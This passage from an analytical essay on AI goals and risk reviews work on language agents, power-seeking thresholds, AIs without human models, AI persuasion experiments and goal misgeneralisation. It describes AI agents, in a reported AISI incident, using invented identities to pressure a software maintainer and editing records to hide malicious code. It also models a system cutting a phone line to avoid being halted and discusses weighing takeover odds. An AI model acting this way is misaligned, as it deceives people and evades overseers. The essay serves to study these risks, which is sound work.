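Marks and colleagues aren't sure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers. They describe two extremes. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons. In that case, we can learn little from the Assistant's human goals about what the whole system will do.

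### Goals written in English

People could also put an AI's goals in human terms by writing them down. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) discuss *language agents*, programs that keep their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in files. A language agent uses a language model to summarise what it observes, add this to its beliefs and work out what to do next. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each character has a written backstory and a growing record of memories. Every day the language model turns the important memories into a plan for the next day.

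They argue that this design helps with three problems. One is that programmers find it hard to express a goal as a numerical reward. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the robot learned to turn the red brick upside down. With a language agent, the researchers could have written "stack the red brick on the blue one".

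Another problem is goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the reward is right. In one experiment, AIs learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When moved to a world with many keys and few chests, the AIs kept collecting keys as if they were valuable in themselves. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a language agent would keep ends and means apart, because its files record which is which. The files also help with the third problem, that people can't easily tell why a neural network does what it does, because someone could read the agent's plan before it acted.

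They put a number on the benefit. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, had estimated the chance that people would lose control of human-level AI, with catastrophic results, by multiplying four probabilities:

$$0.4\times0.65\times0.4\times0.95\approx 10\%$$

These are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they succeed in permanently disempowering humanity, and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should reduce the total about tenfold. As an illustration with invented figures, the total would be about 1% if the first and third chances fell to 15% and the second to 50%.

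Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that none of their arguments requires the agents to have real beliefs or desires, so Searle could accept the case for safety. The weak point is the language model that reads the files, because a sentence in a file affects behaviour only through that model, which has its own training and tendencies. In the mazes of Arghal and colleagues, a model with a written goal still sometimes went out of its way for a useless key, which is the same confusion of ends and means that written goals were supposed to prevent. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their argument on the Alignment Forum, a reader asked why they hadn't discussed attacks on the underlying model.

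The philosopher Yum objected that an agent that exactly follows the instructions in its file would also follow instructions written by a criminal. Kirk-Giannini replied that the claim was only about the risk of losing control of an AI.

### Carlsmith on alien drives

In 2025 Carlsmith returned to the subject in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay about the main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As he summarises it, current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training, these AIs will most want a world that people would find worthless, and superintelligent AIs will be able to take over and create it.

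Carlsmith questions the first step. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but gave them desires for food and sex rather than for genetic fitness. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't have made people aim directly at genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model, by contrast, learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before its developers start rewarding it for being honest and helpful. He accepts that a system can know a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks that learning the concept first makes training more likely to produce a motive based on it.

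Carlsmith also notes that AIs have deceived people, tried to copy themselves to other computers and resisted being shut down. Mostly they seem to have had reasons people can recognise, such as staying helpful or harmless, finishing a task or playing a familiar character. Some may have come to value survival or power for its own sake. He had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a truly strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

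This is some evidence for human-like motives, but it is biased. Tests of misbehaviour often give the model a goal in English, so it isn't surprising when the misbehaviour serves a goal that people can name. Carlsmith concedes a similar bias in studies of models' internals, where researchers are more likely to notice the patterns they understand. He also argues, fairly, that people who treat every strange failure as evidence that AI is hard to make safe should learn something when a model behaves well in an unfamiliar situation.

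Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whether or not people actually have them, so wanting paperclips would count. Even if he is right about where AIs get their concepts, it doesn't follow that they are safe.

He isn't confident that he is right, either. He got a "fairly creepy" impression of a strange mind from reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in a study of scheming. He thinks it quite plausible that if we really understood today's AIs, we would find that their motives are alien. So most of the essay is about whether an AI with alien motives could still be safe.

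### Saying no to power

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that people would trust to run the whole future without correction from one that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue. He accepts that even slightly wrong values could be disastrous in the first kind, but he doesn't think anyone should be trying to build it. For the second kind, the AI's idea of an ideal world matters less than whether it turns down chances to seize power.

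He describes that choice in terms of four motives, which can be put into a rough formula. Suppose an attempt to take over has a probability $p$ of succeeding. The AI will try if

$$pA-(1-p)F-I>S$$

Here $A$ is the AI's ambition, or how much it wants the power, and $F$ is how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt. $I$ is its inhibition against the methods it would have to use, and $S$ is how satisfied it would be with its best option if it behaved. With invented values of 10 for $A$ and $F$, 3 for $I$ and 1 for $S$, a 50% chance of success makes the left side −3, and the AI behaves. A 99% chance makes it 6.8, and the AI tries to take over. If $I$ were 9 instead of 3, the AI would behave even with a 99% chance of success.

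Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many drives will probably be open-ended, so that the AI always wants more. Carlsmith replies that some ambition is enough to motivate a takeover only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI, because success is nearly certain and there are so many routes that it can find one it has no inhibition against. He doesn't expect AIs of intermediate ability to be in that position, especially if people limit what they can do.

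The inhibition he has in mind applies to actions, not to their results. An honest person won't tell a lie, even if telling the truth now will lead her to tell five lies later. Someone who wanted to minimise the number of lies would lie now. An AI that follows instructions in this way would let people shut it down, even though it could then follow no more instructions. It could still work towards making money over ten years if someone told it to, but only as part of following that instruction.

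Such an inhibition might not need to be human. Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI is dangerous only if one of those differences makes it accept a chance to seize power. Two honest people may also disagree about odd hypothetical cases, and we can still trust both. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise cats reliably in ordinary use even though it misidentifies specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

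The classifier helps explain why Carlsmith is less worried than Yudkowsky was about smiley faces. Creating the most cat-like image possible means searching for whatever image the classifier scores highest, and that search will find any flaw in the classifier's concept of a cat. Sorting ordinary photographs is much less likely to expose those flaws. Carlsmith thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like sorting, because the AI only has to pass over dishonest actions rather than find the most honest one possible.

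That difference is real, but it shrinks when the same AI is searching hard for profitable plans. An AI that mustn't lie may find a plan that deceives people without technically lying, and a better planner will find more plans of this kind. Carlsmith counts this as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is deciding how strong the inhibition should be, since the AI will override a weak one when enough is at stake and may become too cautious to be useful if it is too strong. He also takes seriously the worry that very intelligent minds tend to want to pursue their own aims and may not stay obedient.

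An AI with perfectly human concepts could have all of these problems too. If it had enough ways to take over, it could probably find an honest one. So human concepts aren't enough for safety, and if Carlsmith is right about schmonesty, they aren't strictly necessary either.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make an AI more capable only while it had no opportunity to go rogue, then test it at its new level before trusting it with more. That might work, but it depends on developers' patience. Carlsmith doesn't recommend relying on this approach for long, and calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power. He hopes that less powerful AIs can help people find a better method.

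### Training that doesn't imitate people

Carlsmith's point about early concepts and Heylighen's about plausible steps both depend on what a model learns from human text. Developers now add training that rewards something other than imitating that text. They train reasoning models, for example, on problems in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, compare this to the way AlphaZero mastered board games. They think imitation gave language models roughly human goals, and that this later training could make those goals stranger again.

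This is a serious problem for Heylighen's argument. If training rewards only the final answer, it strengthens whatever steps led to that answer, whether or not a person would have found them plausible. That is closer to how Bostrom's paperclip-maker chooses its steps. Still, the training starts with a model that has already learned many human concepts, and nobody has shown how much training it would take to replace them as the basis of the model's goals.

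If the motives became less human, they would also become harder to predict. People predict one another partly by imagining what they would do themselves. This works for an AI that values honesty, but not for one that values schmonesty, at least where the two differ. Its past behaviour would be a guide only while its situation stayed much the same. Carlsmith agrees that this makes it harder to ensure that an AI that is safe in testing stays safe afterwards.

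### The trouble with human motives

An AI with thoroughly human goals might be no safer. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans themselves are a catastrophic risk to humanity. People compete for scarce resources, which can lead even rational people into crime and war. AIs may come to compete with us in the same way. Salib and Goldstein propose a legal remedy rather than a technical one. They would give sufficiently capable AIs the right to own property, make contracts and bring some lawsuits, so that these AIs have more to gain from cooperating than from fighting.

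Heylighen denies that language models would want to dominate anyone. He says that animals and people evolved to compete, whereas developers select AI for usefulness, which tends to make it submissive. He makes an exception for AIs that can copy themselves without human help, because selection would then favor the copies that spread fastest, as it does with computer viruses.

His argument works against the idea that any intelligent thing must want power, but it fits badly with his claim that models absorb human values from text. Human writing is full of people who want power, including the Roman emperors and medieval kings he mentions. A model could learn to act like an ambitious person without having evolved as one, just as it can express emotions it has no obvious use for. For example, Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that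 its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

### Telling the views apart

An AI's attempt to seize power would fit either account, because an ambitious human-like character and an alien optimiser might both try it. A more informative test would be whether an ordinary description of the AI's goal still predicted its behaviour when it had new options. Observers could write down what they thought it wanted, then give it choices where that goal and its near substitutes would lead to different actions. To distinguish honesty from schmonesty, for example, they could give it a chance to mislead someone with a literally true statement, or to tell a lie that none of its training would have penalised.

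If the AI has goals in human terms, its choices should keep following some concept or character that people recognise. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a description in human terms should fit the AI's choices in familiar situations but fail as its options widen. The AI would then give up things any recognisable character would want, in exchange for something nobody had thought to name. Marks and colleagues likewise say that behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their account. Repeating the test after each stage of reinforcement learning would show whether Salib and Goldstein are right to worry about that training.

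Observers would need to make their predictions in advance, because people too easily read human motives into behavior they have already seen. In the 1960s many users credited a program called ELIZA with understanding and empathy, although it did little more than turn their own statements into questions.

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a test that could be adapted for this purpose. A model works as an assistant in an organisation and learns from staff emails that someone has made a decision affecting its work. The researchers score how often it acts against the decision by arguing, bargaining for an exemption, leaking information or putting pressure on the person in charge. They repeat each case with eight different goals in the model's instructions. If its resistance depended on the goal as a person's would, that would suggest the written goal was guiding it. If it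 resisted equally whatever the goal, something else would be responsible, though that could still be a human motive, such as wanting to keep its job.

Suppose the model accurately explained how a leak would hurt its colleagues, then leaked the information to keep its job. That would fit the view that it holds goals in human terms, and would be evidence against the view that a system which understands what people want will do what they want. It would not be evidence for or against Searle's view.

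## Whether serious harm requires a model of human psychology

An AI whose goal has nothing to do with people may still need to understand them to reach it, but a planner can take people into account while knowing little about them. This matters because someone could accept that a machine might want only titanium cubes and still think it couldn't do much damage without a good grasp of human psychology, since people would see what it was doing and stop it.

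### A noisy factory

Suppose an automated system runs a factory for 100 days with the objective of producing as many units as it can. It can run the machines loudly and make 2 units a day, or quietly and make 1.5. According to its records, the neighbours got the factory halted on day 20 in 40% of past loud runs and never got a quiet run halted.

A loud run makes 200 units if it lasts the full 100 days and 40 if it ends on day 20, so on average it makes

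$$0.6\times200+0.4\times40=136$$

A quiet run makes 150 units, which is more than a loud run makes on average when neighbours stop 40% of loud runs on day 20. The system therefore runs quietly. It needs no idea of annoyance to make this choice, although someone living next door might think it considerate. It uses only how often loud runs were stopped, and it would choose the same way if an overheating motor had stopped them equally often on the same day. If the neighbours succeeded less than about 31% of the time, the system would choose the loud plan. If nobody could halt the factory, a loud run would make 200 units and the system would choose it however much the noise bothered people.

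In a loose sense, the 40% is already a model of people, since it predicts something they do. But the system has no model of human psychology, meaning any representation of what the neighbours want, believe or feel.

Frequencies can lead the system to act against the neighbours. Suppose that the local phone line happened to be down during some of the loud runs, and that the neighbours halted only 5% of those. With the line down, a loud run makes 192 units on average (these numbers are also invented). If the system can switch the line off, it has a reason to do so, although it has no idea what a complaint is.

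This would probably not work for long. The neighbours would notice that the phones failed whenever the noise began, and one of them would walk to the town hall. The 5% figure came from accidental faults, and it stops being accurate once people respond to the system's actions. A system that understood why the neighbours were phoning could have predicted that someone would go in person. Without that understanding, it would have to learn from its failures, and it may not get the chance if people switch it off for good after the first one.

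A model of human psychology is therefore most useful against people who adapt, in situations with no past record. Deep Blue could do without one because the rules of chess limit an opponent's next move, whereas nobody can list everything an angry neighbour might do.

### What different harms require

A machine that takes a hospital's electricity to compute digits of pi needs to know about power lines but not about patients. A system could likewise release a toxic chemical or crash a power grid with good knowledge of chemistry or engineering. Attacks on software can be purely technical too, because a flaw in a program exists regardless of what the program's owner thinks.

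Other harms depend on a person's decision. To deceive someone, a system has to produce a story that person will find credible. Blackmail, as in Heylighen's example of a user's boss, works only if the victim would rather give in than let a secret out. It is much harder to see how a system could plan such harms from a table of past halts.

Many disasters would involve both. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on distinguishing four steps: the start of a failure, its spread, the failure of the barriers that should have stopped it, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the others.

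A system may need no model of human psychology to start causing serious harm, but a detailed one to sustain it. For example, crashing a power grid is a technical problem, but keeping it down for months means countering thousands of engineers who keep changing how they try to restart it.

### Strategic awareness

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is about the second kind of problem. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, and it isn't cleverer than the people cleaning it up. An AI that sought power would be working against the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith accepts that AIs that don't seek power could do a lot of harm, but he thinks the power they already have limits that harm. Such AIs also wouldn't fight to keep their power, so he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the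 problem before it threatened everyone.

He focuses on AIs with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. And they have *strategic awareness*, meaning the models they plan with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping various forms of power over people and the environment.

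Roughly, a strategically aware AI could predict what would happen if it got more computing power or resisted being switched off, as accurately as a person could, and it would use these predictions to plan. The Go program AlphaGo isn't strategically aware, because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars aren't either, since as he understands it they combine a fairly crude map for choosing a route with short-term predictions of the traffic. A language model might be able to predict the results of gaining computing power or resisting shutdown and still not qualify, if it never used those predictions to plan.

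The factory system fails this test. It can predict what happens after a loud run, but it has no basis for predicting what would happen if it locked the gates. To predict that as well as a person could, it would have to foresee that the people outside might call the police or cut the power. So strategic awareness requires some ability to predict people.

It is less clear that serious harm requires a model of human psychology. Carlsmith doesn't specify how an AI has to represent anything, only that we can predict its behaviour correctly by treating it as though it planned with a model of the world. An AI that had been through a million simulated lock-ins might know that a power cut usually follows within hours, without representing anyone's anger. In that situation it would do as well as an AI that did represent the anger, but it would do worse if the people outside tried something that wasn't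 in the simulations.

An AI can also model human psychology without having strategic awareness. Carlsmith lists predicting human responses among tasks that don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level AIs had reached when he wrote. A program that predicts which advertisement a person will click on may hold a lot of information about people without planning anything. How much an AI knows about human minds is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is, unless we also know what it uses that knowledge for.

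### AIs that know nothing about people

If some dangers do depend on an AI having a model of human psychology, one precaution would be to build AIs without one. The AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that more people should work on this. At the time, almost all practical safety work instead used people's statements, choices or approval to teach machines what people want.

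Kumar and Garrabrant worried mainly about checking an AI's work. They imagined asking a very capable AI to design a transit system for a new city. In a first test on invented data, its designs look sensible and come with good arguments. A design that looks good probably is good if the AI knows about transport but not about people. If the AI also has an accurate model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI has learned what we look for. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests, which makes the mark a less reliable measure of how well the student knows the subject.

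Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI without a model of human psychology produces good designs 10% of the time. Inspectors approve 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones, so an approved design has a 67% chance of being good. Now suppose a second AI has such a model. The model helps it understand what passengers need, so half its designs are good, but it also makes the bad designs more convincing. Inspectors still approve 90% of the good designs but now approve 60% of the bad ones, so an approved design has a 60% chance of being good. The second AI is a much better designer, but inspecting its work is nearly useless, because approval raises our confidence in a design from 50% to only 60%, compared with 10% to 67% for the first AI.

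Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about ordinary programming errors. If a mistake reverses the sign of an AI's objective, it would be better for that objective to concern abstract puzzles than human happiness. A reader pointed out that something like this had already happened at OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model on human ratings. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of a penalty, so the text stayed coherent. The people rating the text were told to give sexually explicit passages very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem when it had finished.

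They also worried about manipulation. They thought a system that can predict which mistakes we make and which loopholes we overlook would need only a small change to exploit them. One reader found this close to magical thinking. He imagined a police data scientist who builds a simple statistical program to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and asked whether we should worry that it was nearly a program for committing the perfect crime. The objection is fair for a program that only predicts, but weaker for a planner, which can already search for actions that achieve its goal. A planner would need only the predictions to search for crimes that nobody will solve.

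Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that removing the human model doesn't remove every kind of deception. If inspectors reject a strange design, the engineers will adjust the AI and try again until the inspectors are satisfied. Over many rounds, this favours designs whose faults the inspectors can't see. Moths evolved to match tree bark in a similar way, without understanding anything about birds, because birds ate the moths they could see. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure would be weaker than the pressure from an AI aiming directly at approval, since it acts only once per round.

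Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed that few people were working on AIs without human models, but thought such AIs would not be very useful. He started from all the ways an AI could behave, only a few of which we would want. Each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities, so twenty bits cut them down by a factor of about a million. A general rule such as "prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few bits. The most useful AI would collect the most information of this kind and interpret it correctly, so it would end up understanding people very well. He thought an AI without human models would be more like the voice assistant Siri than the AI character in the film *Her*.

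Shah could see only two situations in which people would accept this loss. Every country might agree not to build the more useful kind of AI, or one developer might get so far ahead of its rivals that it could take control of the situation even with a weaker AI. In the second case, the AI would have to help without considering how society would respond to anything it did, so people would have to make the plan and use the AI for a particular piece of technology. Shah thought this would be very hard, though he said he was relying mostly on intuition.

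It is also difficult to say what counts as having no model of humans, because even a set of logic puzzles contains some information about whoever wrote them. One participant in the discussion suggested aiming for more specific results, such as an AI that never asks what kind of agent built it, or one that asks but never concludes that its designer probably has a very small working memory.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of the idea that he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools to inspect its internal workings and make sure it wasn't reasoning about other subjects. He expected such a model to be much worse at deceiving people than one with a detailed picture of human behaviour. It might still solve problems like protein folding or nanotechnology design, which could be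 very valuable.

Hubinger acknowledged several weaknesses. A model that never considers anything outside its subject might still create another model that does. He thought the most powerful versions would probably have reasons to gain power, putting them at odds with people. Such models also couldn't help make other AIs safe, since their own safety depends on never thinking about humans. They might make powerful technology cheap, including the technology for building more dangerous AIs, without making anyone better at controlling it.

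Hubinger's proposal is useful here even if nobody carries it out, because it describes a system that could change the world without a model of human psychology. Developers have mostly done what Shah expected and trained the leading AIs on enormous amounts of human writing, so a capable AI that knows nothing about people is, for now, mostly hypothetical.

### What made an AI persuasive

Persuasion seems to need a model of human psychology more than almost any other skill does, and there is better evidence on persuasion than on most kinds of harm. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with almost 7,000 members of the public. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked to an AI and some to a human, and the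 researchers didn't tell them which.

The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were each paid for about eight hours of research. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further on a 100-point scale than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AIs moved ratings another 4.6 points.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but they weren't significantly more persuasive, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

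Slowing the AI down worked much better. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AIs wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it both fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7. Across all the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

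The AI's advantage over experts seems to have come mainly from how much it said rather than from unusual insight into the person it was talking to. The human persuaders' accounts fit this. Most said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones.

Persuasion may still require psychology. Even the slower AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, and it had to answer whatever the other person had just written. All the AIs had learned from human text, so we can't tell from the experiment how persuasive a system without that background would be. The slowdown also changed both the length and the speed of the messages, so we can't conclude that the number of claims was the cause.

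Getting people to act may draw on other skills. In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They raised donations by about 7p per person compared with a neutral chat, while the AI raised them by about 21p. People also rated the AI higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, with the largest difference in getting them to form a definite intention to give. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who felt convinced may simply have given the AI high marks for everything.

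When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. An AI trying to change a country's politics this way would probably have to keep talking to people. Another limitation is that the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about low-stakes matters.

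One result supports Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about inspections. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. An inspector with hours to check a design should do better than a volunteer in a 14-minute chat, but an AI that can produce claims faster than anyone can check them still has an advantage, even if it knows little about the inspector.

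### The software maintainer

An effect that fades within months can still do damage if the AI needs only one person to agree once. In July 2026 an AI agent sought such agreement from a real person while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened when some of the agents went beyond the exercise and onto the open internet.

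In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and then used invented identities to press one of them to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer saw that the code was malicious and refused it.

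AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but in several cases only a person's alertness had prevented it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI's explanation is that the agent kept looking for ways to complete its task, and some of those it found involved people.

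The circumstances were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it had to go outside the exercise to solve the challenge, although it behaved the same way in other runs where it had what it needed. AISI isn't sure when the agent realised it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the situation was fictional. If the agent believed it was writing to imaginary people, its behaviour doesn't show that it would treat real people the same way.

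The incident is still good evidence that an agent with a purely technical goal, in this case solving a puzzle, can end up using psychology to reach it. Inventing supporters makes sense only if approval from several people is more persuasive than a request from one, and tidying up the record makes sense only if the old version would arouse suspicion.

It is harder to tell whether the agent represented what the maintainer believed. A language model has read about many confidence tricks and might follow the pattern without working out what this particular person knew. Researchers could test this in a simulation by varying who had already seen the suspicious message. If the maintainer had read it, an agent that tracks beliefs should try a different excuse, since hiding the message would achieve little, while an agent that follows a pattern would hide it anyway. The difference matters to the maintainer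 only if he does something the pattern doesn't cover.

### Harm from a system that models no minds

A system with no model of human psychology could still cause side effects. Carlsmith is right that the power such a system already has limits the harm it can do, but that limit is high if people have entrusted it with running a power grid. Because it would not anticipate a new form of resistance, people would have a good chance of stopping it if they noticed in time, but the worst damage might take only minutes.

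An AI could also attack other machines. Some of the agents' attempts in the AISI incident targeted automated tools that might carry out hidden instructions without any human decision. A human maintainer stopped the most serious attempt. If AIs take over more of the work of reviewing changes, getting a harmful change approved becomes a technical problem that a system could solve without knowing anything about people.

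A person could supply the understanding of psychology. Someone who wanted to hurt others could use Hubinger's science AI to design a chemical weapon and do the lying himself, so the AI would need to know only the chemistry. The AI wouldn't be pursuing a goal against everyone's wishes in this case, but the harm to the victims would be just as serious.

Some losses involve no contest. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people gradually handing over so many decisions to AI systems that they lose any real influence over their future, without any disaster occurring. The loss would be permanent only if people also lost every realistic way to take the decisions back. A system could contribute to this just by being cheaper and more reliable than the people it replaced, because nobody would be trying to stop it.

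## What experiments show about the terms in which systems hold their goals

A system that has never seen human writing can't have learned its goals from it. Researchers have trained many such systems to play games. Because they know exactly what they rewarded, they can check whether a system learned to pursue that or something else.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still coped well with the enemies and obstacles, but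 it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In training, going right had always led to the coin, so the reward didn't indicate which of the two the agent's makers cared about, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, the researchers made a wall that it could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. Like Dreamer, the agent had a critic to value situations and an actor to choose moves. The critic gave its highest values to standing just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. So the two parts had learned different targets, and neither was the coin. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic alone would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

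A success rate alone could also mislead. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent of the same kind got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it by accident in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the first agent's greater skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

The failure with the coin was easy to fix once people knew about it. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to go for coins anywhere. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner was harder to correct. It kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area. These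 remedies depend on somebody noticing which things always occur together in training. That is easy with a coin and a wall, but may be very hard with a goal such as "help people".

In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A person would probably have called the target "the yellow line", but the agent's choices depended more on colour than on shape. In the same paper's experiment with keys and chests, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner of the screen, where the keys it already had were displayed.

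Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals could explain the same behaviour. Their descriptions, "go right" and "collect keys", predict the agents' moves fairly well, but they don't show that any agent had the concept of a key. The experiments are still good evidence that a system can pursue a target competently without sharing its makers' idea of it.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

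People easily understand a goal like "go right", but a much stronger player might use concepts that no person has. AlphaZero is a good place to look for such concepts because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such concepts from it and teach them to people.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another, who can then use it to solve a problem. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers, $v$, that would separate the two:

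$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\geq\;v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{at every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's internal activity $t$ steps into the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same point in a rejected one. Multiplying each activity value by the matching number in $v$ and adding up the results gives a score, and the preferred line must score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Many choices of $v$ would satisfy this condition, so the researchers used a method that favours those made up mostly of zeros. If AlphaZero chose a line because it avoided something, the inequality is reversed.

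The researchers then kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero rarely chose the right moves for it but could learn to choose them from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them too well, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

Four of the world's best chess players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Together, they answered 13 of 52 puzzles correctly before studying AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 52 afterwards.

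One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, and then withdrew it. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, which looked natural. But the extra step lured Black's pawn forward and weakened Black's king. Several moves later, this allowed White to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

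Another concept involved accepting fewer pieces in return for more space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that human habits get in the way. Players learn early to count the value of their pieces and get the king to safety, and AlphaZero gives both less weight. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

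The gain is impressive for players who were already so strong, but the study was small. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves.

So people may still be able to understand a concept that is new to them. But this study could hardly have found a concept that people can't understand, because the researchers kept only concepts that another player could learn from examples. We can't estimate how common such concepts are from the 97.6% they discarded, because those probably include familiar ideas and ideas that apply in only one position. The method also misses any concept that a simple weighted sum can't capture.

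All of these concepts concern *how* to win. AlphaZero has the same final goal as every chess player, so someone who can't follow its plan still knows what the plan is for. The study is therefore evidence that a system can pursue a familiar goal by unfamiliar means. People might fail to see what such a system was about to do, even if they knew its goal. The researchers weren't looking for a final goal that was itself made of unfamiliar concepts.

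### From bad code to bank robbery

A language model already has human concepts, and a little further training can change which of them guide its behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests in the insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues tried to explain. The model then showed broad malice, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

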